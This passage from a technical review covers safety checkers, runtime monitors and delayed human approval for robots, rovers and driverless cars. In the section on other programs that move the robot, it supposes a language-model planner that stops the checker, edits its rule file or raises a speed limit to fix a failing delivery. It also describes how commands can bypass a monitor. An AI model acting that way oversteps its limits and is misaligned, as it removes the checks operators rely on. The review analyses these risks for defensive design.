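A rule that considered only the margin did as well as the shield or better in every system. However, the expiry rates count only the actions that each rule let through, so a rule can score well by refusing too much. Shraga and colleagues examined this in the sensor network by also comparing average reward, which measures how well the network performed. The average reward was −960 both with the shield and without an expiry rule, but fell to −1,050 with the margin-only rule and −1,200 with a fixed deadline. The shield therefore avoided the loss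 of reward from excessive refusals in this system. For the other four systems, the reported expiry rates alone cannot show whether a rule scored well by refusing too much.

A faster checker would have helped much more in some systems than in others. In the sensor network, the correct verdict had changed for nearly half of proposed actions after one step, and that share barely grew over the next seven. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. These figures include both actions that became acceptable and actions that became unacceptable.

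The replay cannot show what would have happened if the system had waited for the approval. If the recording were of the tote robot, which started driving as soon as it proposed a delivery, the robot would already be some way down the aisle eight steps later. Testing the original command against that state would reveal little about a robot that had waited at the start. Refusing an action would also change the states that follow, but the replay still uses the recorded ones. The steps do not all represent the same length of time, so the expiry rates cannot be converted into rates per second of delay.

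Shraga and colleagues also assumed in the shield experiment that every initial approval was correct. In a separate test, four language models judged actions in the sensor network, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of these approvals may have been wrong from the start. The researchers did not test the shield together with a language model, so its effect is unknown when some approvals are wrong from the start and others expire later.

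### Checking before the action and monitoring during it

A check before the action cannot respond to anything that happens later, so Qin and colleagues added a monitor that runs during execution. They tested the check and the monitor together in simulated trials with a robot arm on a mobile base. In half of the trials, the planner proposed a prohibited action. In the other half, it proposed a permitted action, and the simulation then introduced a problem, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

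Before execution, the checker intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorized actions, compared with 59.5% for a simpler set of fixed rules. Two other filters also reached 96.2%, because all three used the same checks at this stage. One imitated RoboGuard, and the other imitated AutoRT, a system that screens a robot's tasks against a written "constitution". None of the three refused a permitted action, which Qin and colleagues attribute partly to the unusually clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation.

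The two filters detected none of the violations that occurred after execution began, and the robot continued unsafely in every case. With the monitor, the system detected 61.3% of these violations, and the reported rate of unsafe continuation fell to 22.2%.

Much of this difference follows from how the experiment was set up. The researchers gave the two filters no monitor, so the filters could not detect anything during execution. The simulation decided at random whether the researchers' own monitor noticed each violation, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the type of site, so the monitor never had to recognise one from sensor data. These four settings average 60%, so the measured 61.3% mostly reproduces the researchers' own inputs. They address this concern by varying the probability from 0 to 1 and showing that detection rises with it. This confirms that the simulation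 responds to the setting, but it does not show what a real monitor would detect.

The monitor did worst with people, detecting only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. This also follows mainly from the settings. The monitor reacted to people at only one of the four types of site, the one meant to be shared with humans, where it had a 90% chance of detecting them. A quarter of 90% is 22.5%, close to the measured value. Qin and colleagues regard this as a matter of calibration, because the monitor was deliberately set to ignore people elsewhere. But a person who walks into an area that was supposed to be empty may be in particular danger, because the robot has not been set up for people there.

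The 22.2% may also understate how often the robot carried on unsafely. The monitor missed 38.7% of violations, 16.5 percentage points more than were counted as unsafe continuation. Tests that varied the detection probability suggest an explanation. Detected violations and unsafe continuations together made up 79.6% of all violations at the reported settings up to 0.6, and 96.4% at 0.8 and above. The increase is almost exactly one-sixth of all violations, which is the share that involved a person, and the monitor reacts to people only above a setting of 0.7. The count of unsafe continuations therefore seems to leave out violations involving people whom the monitor ignored. If it included every missed violation, the rate would be 38.7%.

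How much a real monitor would add to a filter depends on whether it can recognise danger from sensor data in time.

### From microseconds to seconds

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *HomeSafe-Bench*. They collected 438 short videos of household robots doing something dangerous, made with a video-generation model or in a physics simulator. People marked when the danger first became visible, when harm became unavoidable and when it occurred. *HomeSafe-Bench* sets the deadline for a useful warning at 200 milliseconds before harm becomes unavoidable.

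Their own monitor, HD-Guard, uses two models that interpret video. The smaller one runs continuously and classifies the scene as safe, uncertain or dangerous. If the result is uncertain, a larger model also assesses the scene while the smaller one keeps running. HD-Guard took 3.10 seconds on average, compared with 3.07 seconds for the smaller model alone and 6.25 seconds for another large model.

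HD-Guard warned in the best period, after the danger became visible and before the deadline, in only 15% of the videos. It warned too early in 25% and missed the danger in 32%. The model with the highest overall score warned in the best period in 22% of the videos, but too early in 54%. Since every video contained a hazard, the benchmark cannot measure how often these monitors would interrupt a robot working safely.

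The delay may make results worse in practice than the scores, because the models give each warning as a time in the video and the scores apparently do not add the time needed to compute it. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard compensates for its delay by warning 2.39 seconds early on average. But the delay is about 0.7 seconds longer than that, and an average does not guarantee that any particular warning arrives in time. The researchers also note that hazards in changing surroundings typically develop within one second.

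The checkers and monitors in these studies differ in speed by a factor of several million, mainly because they do different work.

| Study | What the researchers timed | Time | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Two rule checks in a Python simulation | 0.47 microseconds (mean) | Sensing, messages between programs, human approval |
| D'Agati and colleagues | One request on a small computer, including a read from the store | About 6 milliseconds (median) | The planner, the later recheck and release, the controller's cycle |
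| Pu and colleagues | Detecting a danger in video | 3.10 seconds (mean) | Delivering the stop command, braking |

None of these figures is a worst case, and the checks start from different information. The rule checks receive a ready-made value indicating that a person is nearby, the networked checker has to fetch that value from a store, and the video monitor has to infer it from images. A robot that combined a fast rule check with a slow video model would still act on information about three seconds old. At 1.5 metres per second, the tote robot travels about 4.6 metres in that time.

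The fastest checker that D'Agati and colleagues tested under changing conditions approved every outdated command, because it kept its own copy of the line's state and never refreshed it. Their own checker was the slowest in the comparison because it read the store each time, but it approved none of the commands whose conditions had changed before the check.

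## Differences between the approved command and the robot's motion

In the experiments on expired approvals, conditions changed while a command was waiting. But a robot's motion can differ from the approved action even if conditions stay the same, because each layer below the checker adds details that the action left open. Those details can break a policy rule or make the motion dangerous.

Suppose the checker approves the command "carry the tote to the station" for a tote robot that also has an arm. A learned policy controls the arm, which sets the tote down at the end.

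| Layer | What it receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | A destination | The aisles the robot drives through |
| Motion planner | A route | The exact curve, and the speed at each point |
| Learned policy | An instruction and camera images | The arm's next movements |
| Controller | A trajectory or a list of movements | Motor signals |
| Motors and wheels | Motor signals | Delay, slip and other deviations |

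The checker approved the destination and perhaps a top speed. It had none of the entries in the right-hand column.

### The route that the action leaves out

RoboGuard compares a plan's listed actions with its safety formulas. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GARV* that this comparison misses any place the robot only passes through. For example, a plan to go to the laboratory passes the check against the rule "never go to the construction area" because the plan doesn't mention the construction area. But if the only route to the laboratory goes through the construction area, the robot will break the rule.

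GARV checks the routes as well as the listed actions:

1. An engineer supplies a graph of places and an action contract, which specifies every route the navigation software might take for each action.
2. The program follows these routes from place to place. At each point it records the robot's location, the state of the safety rule and the current step of the plan.
3. If any route breaks the rule, the program reports that route. If none does, it certifies the plan.
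4. If the robot can be made to follow a particular route, the program looks for the cheapest safe one.

The certificate covers every route in the contract, so it holds for the robot only if the contract includes every route the robot could take, not just the one the navigation software is expected to choose. If two routes to the packing station are equally long and one crosses a maintenance zone, the software may choose the safe route in a test and the other in operation. In one of Das and colleagues' test cases, the selected route was safe but an equally short alternative was not, and GARV refused to certify the action. In another, all the shortest routes were safe, but allowing one extra step admitted an unsafe detour.

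The main test had 28 plans. Twelve led through a forbidden area they did not mention, and GARV exposed all twelve. It also gave the expected answer for the other 16, of which 14 were safe and two explicitly violated the rule. Das and colleagues designed the twelve plans to contain this problem, so the result shows that the method works as intended but does not measure how common the problem is.

They also ran 14 cases with plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, and rules from RoboGuard. RoboGuard accepted two plans whose routes crossed the construction area, although it had generated the correct rule in both cases. It blocked two plans that named the area, and five others were safe. The remaining five produced no verdict because SPINE described inspections in a format that RoboGuard's checker could not read.

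In another 90 tests, Das and colleagues placed a forbidden area on the shortest route. GARV found a safe route in 72 tests, and in the other 18 none existed within the permitted length. A much simpler method, deleting the forbidden area from the map and searching again, gave the same answers in all 90. It is therefore probably best to handle an ordinary forbidden area by deleting it from the navigation software's map. GARV is more useful for rules that depend on what the robot has already done, such as a rule that it may enter an area only after passing a checkpoint, because deleting the area cannot express them.

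The route check is fast enough for a checker without hard deadlines. On graphs with 100 places and the most generous limit on detours, the median check took about 2 milliseconds, excluding the time to build the graph. But the tests used only static graphs and no physical robot. A missing connection on the map, or an update that changes how the navigation software chooses routes, can invalidate a certificate even if the warehouse hasn't changed.

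### From a route to a trajectory

A certified route does not specify the robot's exact movement. Suppose the tote robot is 80 centimetres long and 60 wide, and the route goes through an aisle 80 centimetres wide. If the robot drives straight along the middle, it has 10 centimetres to spare on each side. If it turns on the spot, its corners sweep a circle one metre across and hit the shelves. A graph of places does not distinguish between these movements, because both happen in the same aisle.

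A good motion planner tests the robot's outline along the whole path and would reject the turn. The assurance then comes from that collision test, which the checker's approval of the route neither replaces nor confirms. The same applies to speed, because a limit of 1.5 metres per second may be fine on a straight section but too fast for a bend with a tall load, and only the trajectory specifies the robot's speed at each point.

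### Action chunks and delay in control steps

At the station, the learned policy takes over. Many such policies produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements computed from one observation. Predicting several movements at once makes the motion smoother and lets the robot run the slow model less often, but the robot carries out the later movements without a new observation.

Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, define the delay d as the number of control steps between an observation and the arrival of its chunk:

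d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

Here δ is the time for computation and communication, Δt is the length of a control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. At 20 steps per second, each step lasts 50 milliseconds, so a delay of 100 milliseconds is two steps. Rounding up is better for a safety margin, because a chunk that arrives partway through a step can take effect only at the next one.

The movements in a chunk are also older than the delay alone suggests. If the robot executes H movements from each chunk and the delay is L steps, the average time between the observation and a movement is

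(H − 1)/2 + L steps.

With five movements per chunk and a delay of two steps, the movements are on average four steps (200 milliseconds) old, and the last is six steps (300 milliseconds) old.

*VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this delay affects three widely used policies on four simulated tasks, mainly with moving targets. When a plate moved at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced the success rate for setting a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Picking up a moving bowl was less sensitive to delay, with the success rate falling from 86.5% to 74.0%. The bowl's centre has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds.

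The tests with almost motionless targets, which moved at one millimetre per second, are more relevant here because they separate the robot's own errors from changes around it. The table gives success rates for π0.5, one of the three policies, with no delay and with a 250-millisecond delay, in one case with the arm pausing during each computation and in the other with the arm still moving.

| Task | No delay | 250 ms, arm pauses | 250 ms, arm keeps moving |
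|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a package into a basket | 93.0% | 91.0% | 76.0% |
| Set a bowl on a plate | 93.5% | 94.5% | 81.0 to 82.5% |

The plate moved only a quarter of a millimetre in 250 milliseconds, too little to explain the loss. When the arm kept moving, it skipped the first five movements of each new chunk, whose time had passed, and executed the next five. These were predicted further into the future and were probably less accurate. Sendai and colleagues found a similar effect on a benchmark with stationary objects and no delay. The robot's success rate fell from 81.8% to 72.2% when it executed 50 movements from each chunk instead of 10.

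These experiments measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it was safe. A bowl that lands beside a plate is harmless, but the same error could injure someone if the arm is setting down a heavy tote next to their hand.

### Corrections to action chunks

Several methods recover some of the lost success by correcting the chunk while the policy generates it or afterwards. Sendai and colleagues add a second, much smaller network that runs in every control step. It takes the latest observation and the planned movement and outputs a correction, which the robot adds to that movement. With a delay of ten steps and 40 movements per chunk, this raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%.

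*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discards movements whose intended time has already passed. The model takes 0.226 seconds to produce each chunk of movements, or about six steps at 25 steps per second, so the robot skips roughly the first six. In simulated tasks with moving objects, this raised the success rate from 39.7% to 47.1%. The remaining movements are still based on images about six steps old.

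A third method steers a chunk, while the policy is still generating it, towards agreement with the movements the robot is already carrying out. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* on fast simulated tasks such as throwing and balancing. At a delay of four steps, the success rate was 68.3%, compared with 49.0% without the correction and 91.5% without any delay. The "barrier" in the title only limits the disagreement between successive chunks, so it gives no assurance about obstacles, unlike the barriers often used in control engineering to keep a machine out of dangerous states.

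A chunk is harder to check in advance if it changes after the policy has finished it. If the small network corrects a chunk after the checker approves it, the robot makes a movement that the checker did not test. If the robot drops the first six movements and fills the time with part of the previous chunk, a checker that simulated the new chunk from its beginning has tested a sequence that the robot never runs.

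An engineer could address the first problem by limiting the corrections. If each correction can shift the arm by at most 2 millimetres and the shifts add up over ten steps, the arm may end up 2 centimetres from the approved path. A checker that requires at least 2 centimetres of extra clearance covers every permitted correction. Without a limit, the checker has to run after the correction in every control step, so it must meet a hard deadline.

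### Approving an instruction does not approve the movements

A checker above a learned policy often approves only the instruction, such as "put the tote on the table". This approval establishes that the task is permitted, but the movement depends on the policy's training and the camera images. Many current policies also generate each chunk of actions by refining random noise, so two runs with the same instruction and image can produce different movements.

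The plate's starting position also has a large effect. Wen and colleagues report that all three policies succeeded in about 97% of runs in the benchmark's original layouts. When they moved the almost motionless plate to other starting points, one policy still set the bowl down correctly in 93.5% of runs, but another, GR00T N1.7, did so in only 56%. A checker that read only the instruction would have approved all of these runs.

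Adding a safety rule to the instruction is not a reliable solution. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports that such rules can have little effect on the movements a policy generates. Learned policies mostly imitate demonstrations, so a kind of warning that was absent from their training data may not change their output.

Tabbara and colleagues propose testing each movement instead. Their filter uses the camera images and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle" to estimate whether the next proposed movement would lead to a violation, and substitutes another movement if so. In a simulated task of picking up and placing a block, collisions with forbidden objects fell from 76% of runs to 46% with the filter, and successful placements fell from 100% to 40%. The controller in the unfiltered runs ignored the rule by design, so the 76%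 does not measure how often a learned policy collides.

The filter has an advantage over a checker of instructions because it tests the actual movement. But it is a learned model, and Tabbara and colleagues say it does not guarantee compliance. A collision rate of 46% would be unacceptable if the object were a person. For now, a physical limit that does not depend on interpreting the scene, such as a low cap on the arm's speed or force, is a better basis for an assurance about injury, although it cannot prevent the arm from knocking over the bottle.

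### Tracking error as a margin around the path

A controller never follows a path exactly. Motors respond with a delay, wheels slip, and a full tote changes how the robot accelerates. The distance between the planned and the actual position is the tracking error. A path check is valid only if its margin is at least as large as the largest possible tracking error.

In the 80-centimetre aisle, a path along the middle leaves 10 centimetres on each side of the robot. Suppose the controller is guaranteed to keep the robot within 15 centimetres of the path. That is 5 centimetres more than the clearance, so the robot could hit a shelf even when the controller works as specified. The path is therefore not verified, although it passed the collision test. The robot may well drive through without touching anything, since its usual error could be 3 centimetres, but the check does not establish this.

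With a 15-centimetre bound, the aisle has to be at least 90 centimetres wide. If the robot's estimate of its own position can also be wrong by 4 centimetres, the margin rises to 19 centimetres and the required width to 98. Driving more slowly may reduce the tracking error enough to use the narrower aisle, but then the approval has to include the lower speed.

FaSTrack, which Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes such a bound in advance. It uses two models of the robot. The planner uses a simple model, such as a point that can move in any direction up to a certain speed. The tracking controller uses a detailed model that includes how quickly the real robot can accelerate and how strongly wind or slip can disturb its motion.

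The computation models tracking as a game in which the planner and the disturbances maximize the error and the tracking controller minimizes it. Let r be the difference between the real robot's state and the planned one. For each r, the computation finds V(r), the largest distance from the planned path that would ever occur if both sides played optimally from there. The smallest value of V over all starting differences is the tracking-error bound. If the robot starts with a difference where V equals this bound and uses the computed controller, it never gets farther from the path than the bound.

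While the robot drives, the planner enlarges every obstacle by the bound and plans with the simple model. The controller looks up its response in a stored table, so neither the planner nor the controller has to repeat the slow computation.

The bound suits a slow or unpredictable planner because it is calculated for the worst planner that obeys the simple model. The planner may change the path at any time, as long as the new path starts at the current planned position and stays within the speed limit. The checker can test the path as a thin line on a map with enlarged obstacles instead of simulating motors and wheels.

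But the amount of computation becomes very large as the detailed model gains variables. The bound also depends on the accuracy of that model, and Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot strayed much farther from its path than its model had predicted.

### Testing whether the real robot still matches the model

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer presented in 2014, addresses this weakness with a test that runs during operation. An engineer first proves that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then uses the model to derive a formula that compares two successive measurements and is true only if the model allows the change from one to the next. Because the derivation is a formal proof, the engineer does not have to trust a separately written monitor.

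In the tote robot's model, a brake command might slow the robot at 3 metres per second squared or more. If the test runs every 0.1 seconds, the speed must fall by at least 0.3 metres per second between measurements. If the robot brakes from 1.5 metres per second and the next measurement is 1.35, the test fails because the speed should be 1.2 or less. The floor may be wet, or the load may be heavier than in the model.

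At the measured rate, the robot would need 0.75 metres to stop instead of 0.375. Every approval based on the shorter distance is now unfounded, even though no one has moved and the route is unchanged. Nothing would prompt the checker to withdraw those approvals unless it received the failed test result.

Comparing measurements detects a deviation only after it has happened, which is too late if the robot in the example had only half a metre left. ModelPlex therefore includes two other tests. One compares the controller's decision with the model before the decision takes effect. The other checks whether the robot would still be safe at the next measurement if reality deviated from the model by up to a chosen amount. Both need to run within the control cycle, so they belong in the controller or next to it, not in a checker that sometimes takes a second to respond.

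When a test fails, the robot should switch to a fallback. But the failure may mean that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, and the fallback's proof may depend on the same assumption. A careful designer therefore verifies the fallback with a lower braking deceleration, perhaps 1.5 metres per second squared, and accepts the longer distances this requires.

### Other programs that can move the robot

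Another program can also send the robot a command that the checker never approved. Schneider requires that no relevant step bypass the monitor and that no program tamper with it. Both requirements already appear in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, in which James Anderson set out three conditions for a reference monitor, the part of a system that decides on every access to a protected resource. The monitor must be invoked every time, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

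In an ordinary ROS 2 robot, the first condition often fails. Programs exchange messages over named channels, and the wheel driver usually applies the latest velocity command on its channel. Navigation software publishes commands there, but a joystick program, a docking routine and a maintenance script may also do so. If the checker approves only navigation goals, commands from the other three reach the wheels unchecked.

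For example, the navigation program might command 0.5 metres per second because people are nearby, while a forgotten test script commands 1.5 metres per second. Each sends its command twenty times a second. The driver alternates between the two, and the robot drives at a speed that neither program requested. The checker's log contains one approved delivery at a permitted speed.

Many robots use a multiplexer, a small program that receives all velocity commands and forwards those from the source with the highest priority. This prevents the alternation but does not check any rules, and the joystick usually has priority over navigation. To satisfy the first condition, the component that enforces the rules must sit after the multiplexer, and the driver must accept commands only from that component. ROS 2 has security functions that can restrict which programs publish on a channel, but they are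 off by default. They also do not stop a program with direct access to the motor controller's serial port from sending commands without using the ROS channel.

A planner that can run commands on the robot's computer may break the second condition. If it has the same permissions as the checker, it could stop the checker, edit the rule file or raise the speed limit in the driver's settings. A language model asked to find out why a delivery keeps failing might raise the limit to fix the failure, without any malicious intent. Running the checker under a separate account reduces this risk, and using separate hardware reduces it further.

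Whether a checker meets the third condition depends on its design. An engineer can read Bui and colleagues' 250-line rule checker in a day. They can also analyze how RoboGuard compares plans with formulas, but the language model that writes the formulas is far too large to verify completely. Even with such a model, an engineer can keep the component that forwards commands small and make it refuse any command without a valid approval. Like Qin and colleagues' proof, this ensures only that the check took place.

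### What it costs to check at the actuator

Checking every command just before it reaches the motors would close most of these routes. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, tried this with a system called SCATE. They began with a small line-following rover and planted malicious code in its control software. The code switched off one motor, and the rover stalled because nothing checked the command.

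SCATE moves the test into a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of the processor that ordinary programs cannot read or change. Before a command goes out, the processor switches to this mode and applies a simple rule. The rule might check whether the speed is within a range, or whether the rover is turning right when it is left of the line.

On a Raspberry Pi running Linux, each switch took about 66 milliseconds. The rover's control program ran five times a second, so each cycle lasted 200 milliseconds. The program sent four commands per cycle, and checking all four took 261 milliseconds. Hasan and Mohan calculated that a program running at this rate could check at most three commands per cycle.

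They therefore check a random selection, using game theory to set the probabilities so that more important commands are checked more often and an attacker cannot predict which will go unchecked. On the rover, they checked two of the four. If all commands are equally likely to be chosen, a single false command goes unchecked half the time. An attacker who falsifies the same command in every cycle has about a 3% chance of going undetected for five cycles, or one second. Random selection is a reasonable deterrent against a sustained attack, but much weaker protection against a single error. At the tote robot's speed, one false command that lasts a full cycle moves it 30 centimetres.

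The delay came mainly from switching modes, not from evaluating the rule. In Hasan and Mohan's simulation of a different processor running a small real-time operating system, a switch took 2 milliseconds. At that speed, a program that runs 50 times a second and needs 10 milliseconds per cycle for its own work could make up to five checks per cycle. The 66-millisecond figure therefore applies to one Linux system from 2023 and is not a general limit on checks near the motors.

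A check on low-level commands also cannot replace the plan checker, since a wheel command does not indicate that the robot is taking a hot pan to a child. A robot that needs both checks has to run the low-level one within the controller's deadline.

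## Deployed robots and vehicles supervised with delay

A check near the motors must keep up with the controller, but the people who supervise Mars rovers and driverless cars take seconds or minutes to respond. They approve a route or answer a question, and the machine steers and brakes by itself.

### How engineers check a drive on Mars

At the average distance between Earth and Mars, about 225 million kilometres, a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes one way, so nobody can steer a rover live. According to NASA, its teams have instead used the same method for 28 years. Human drivers study images of the terrain, mark a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan to the rover, which carries it out.

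The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA, gave Claude orbital images and slope data. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. Anthropic describes the work in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

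JPL engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, which modelled more than 500,000 variables, to verify that the commands suited the flight software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards. Human drivers also reviewed the route. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. The change was small, but a reviewer with only the planner's images would probably have missed the reason for it.

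The approval could remain valid through the 12.5-minute delay because hardly anything relevant changes. Rocks and slopes stay where they are, no other vehicle crosses the route, and the rover does not need to move before its commands arrive. A warehouse robot's approval could easily become outdated in that time.

Perseverance's AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints without further approval from Earth. According to Anthropic, AutoNav has only the rover's own view and cannot plan far ahead, so the rover needs both AutoNav and the waypoints. NASA's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing several possible paths over a height map built from its own data, and the track it took closely matches the planned one. Neither organisation reports how often AutoNav changed the path, so it is unclear how much the rover's own corrections contributed to the drives.

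This arrangement can miss hazards, as it did with an earlier rover. In 2009, Spirit broke through a crust of sulphate-rich soil and became stuck, and months of recovery commands failed to free it (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*). The drivers had misjudged what lay under the surface. Because the ground had not changed since they last looked at it, a faster radio link would probably not have corrected their mistake. The rover also had no working fallback, because stopping does not help once the wheels have sunk.

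### A lunar planner that acts only on measurements

Huang and colleagues use Spirit's loss to argue that a robot should need stronger evidence before taking an action it cannot undo. They designed a checker that applies this principle to a repair robot at an uncrewed lunar outpost, but have tested it only in simulation.

In the main example, a power unit has shut down because a module inside it has failed. The spare in storage turns out to be unusable, and the only good modules are in a neighbouring unit that is switched on. Pulling a module out of a live unit permanently damages the connector, so the robot needs permission from Earth.

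The checker records each fact as true, false or undecided. It changes an entry only on the basis of a measurement, never because the planner or the inventory list claims something. Two rules follow:

- **Reversible actions** may go ahead unless the checker knows that a precondition is false. If the robot reaches for a spare and the shelf is empty, it has only lost time.
- **Irreversible actions** may go ahead only if the checker knows that every precondition is true. If some are undecided, it looks for the quickest set of measurements that would settle them. If no such set can be completed in time, the robot stops and holds.

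One of these preconditions is permission from Earth, which takes about 308.5 seconds to obtain. The flight controllers' review takes 300 seconds, relays and processing take 6, and signal travel takes only 2.5, so eliminating the travel time would hardly shorten the wait.

The request also has a deadline, because the answer must arrive before Earth sets below the lunar horizon. In one set of runs, Earth set 925 seconds after the start, so a request had to leave within 616.5 seconds. In one run, the planner did not propose the request until 723.5 seconds, and the checker put the robot on hold a tenth of a second later.

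Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action starts when a precondition is false, regardless of what the planner proposes or how wrong the inventory is. In 58 runs of the full simulation, the language model 19 times proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The checker withheld all 23. They also tested a more permissive rule, which blocks an action only if a precondition is known to be false. Under that rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight caused damage or dropped cargo where the robot could not retrieve it.

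### Where nothing else changes before the robot acts

The proof assumes that the measurements are correct and that nothing outside the robot changes anything between reading the equipment's status and sending the next command. In simulation, measurement errors rarely led to hazardous actions. About 0.7% of the sensed values were wrong, and no hazardous action occurred. When the researchers raised the error rate to 10% in a simpler simulation, only 4 of 1,000 trials contained a hazardous action.

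The assumption about outside changes is plausible for the position of a crate when one robot works alone at an empty outpost, but harder to accept for electrical equipment. Huang and colleagues allow breakers to trip and units to overheat on their own, but never between the reading and the command. The proof therefore assumes that no outside change occurs in that interval, which remains unprotected.

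A change in that interval could matter a lot, because the rule that applies depends on whether the unit is on. Removing a module from a unit that is switched off is reversible and needs no permission. If something switches the unit back on just after the reading, the checker still allows the removal under that rule, and the robot ruins the connector.

The assumed interval is also too short, because it ends when the command is sent and the damage happens later, when the module leaves its bay. In the simulation, putting an item down, reading its label and picking it up again took about 154 seconds, of which reading took less than six, so a single arm movement may well last a minute. If the unit's power state changes once an hour on average, the probability of a change is about 1 in 36,000 over a tenth of a second but 1.7% over a minute. A mechanical latch that holds the module in place whenever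 the bay is live would remove this risk without a faster checker. Huang and colleagues suggest hardware interlocks for irreversible actions.

In the model, Earth's permission for the removal also stays valid for the rest of the run. But the controllers may have agreed because the neighbouring unit was supplying nothing important, and the model's equipment readings do not include what each unit supplies. If someone connected a critical system to that unit twenty minutes later, the checker would still treat the permission as valid. An expiry time, or a condition on what the unit supplies, would fix this.

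The timing results need caution too, since the simulation stopped its clock whenever the language model was working. A typical call took 16 seconds, and the calls in a typical run totaled 744 seconds. These pauses do not weaken the proof, because the checker reads the equipment's status after the planner has answered. But on a real robot with a planner this slow, Earth would have set before some of the permissions arrived.

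In a busy warehouse, the assumption fails for most of what a checker would want to know.

### How a driverless car uses remote help

Self-driving cars face the same problem as warehouse robots, but at higher speed, so their developers do not make braking depend on a remote person's answer. The car drives itself and requests remote help when it is unsure. Seven companies described their systems in 2026 letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating them.

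Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before sending a proposed plan to a person, who approves it or suggests another path. The car then checks its surroundings again at the moment of execution and does not proceed if an object is in the way. May Mobility also prevents its vehicles from carrying out expired commands.

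In these cars, unlike most of the systems described so far, the slow approval comes first and the car makes the last check on board, where the information is newest. Waymo, which has the largest of these services with more than 3,000 cars, gives an example in which an agent suggested a route, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited until the road was clear. Waymo also writes that its cars settle the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent answers.

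*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the companies' figures for latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and agent.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | not listed |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not listed |
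| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | not listed |
| Zoox | not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The senator's office considers this range a serious risk and cites research on people steering cars remotely, which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make this dangerous. When a remote worker only answers a car's request, the network is the smaller part of the delay. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", so the extra 100 milliseconds each way to the Philippines add little. A car that kept driving at 56 kilometres per hour during a three-second exchange would cover 47 metres, and the answer might concern a place it had already passed. Stopping first, as Motional's cars usually do, therefore matters much more than a faster network.

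Latency deserves more attention at Tesla because, of the seven companies, only Tesla describes remote driving as part of its service in its letter. As a last resort, a Tesla operator can take direct control of a stopped or crawling car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. At 10 miles per hour, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The speed limit keeps the distance travelled during the delay short, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate that distance without the company's latency figure. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

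### A wrong answer about a school bus

A case in Austin, Texas, contradicts the assurance all seven companies gave the senator that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

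On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

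Delay does not explain the wrong answer well. The stop arms were still extended when the car drove off, so an instant "No" would have been just as wrong. The senator's office asks whether the agent might have received outdated images. This remains possible because the NTSB does not describe what the agent saw and has not yet named a probable cause, but the images would have had to be delayed by much more than the 150 milliseconds typical of Waymo's US centres.

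The car already had a fallback, since it was stopped where it could have stayed until the bus left. The agent's answer, based on a wrong fact, released it from this safe state.

The car's ability to reject advice did not help because the car could not establish whether the signals were active, which was why it had asked the agent. An onboard check catches advice that conflicts with something the car can establish itself, such as a cyclist in its path. In any system of this kind, the protection is therefore weakest on the questions for which the vehicle relies most on a person.

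Huang and colleagues' stricter rule for irreversible actions would not have prevented the error either, because it treats a conclusive measurement as true, and the agent's answer would have counted as conclusive. A better safeguard might reflect the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. A false "yes" delays the car by perhaps a minute, but a false "no" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "no" to this question, or keep the car stopped as long as its cameras detect anything resembling an extended stop arm.

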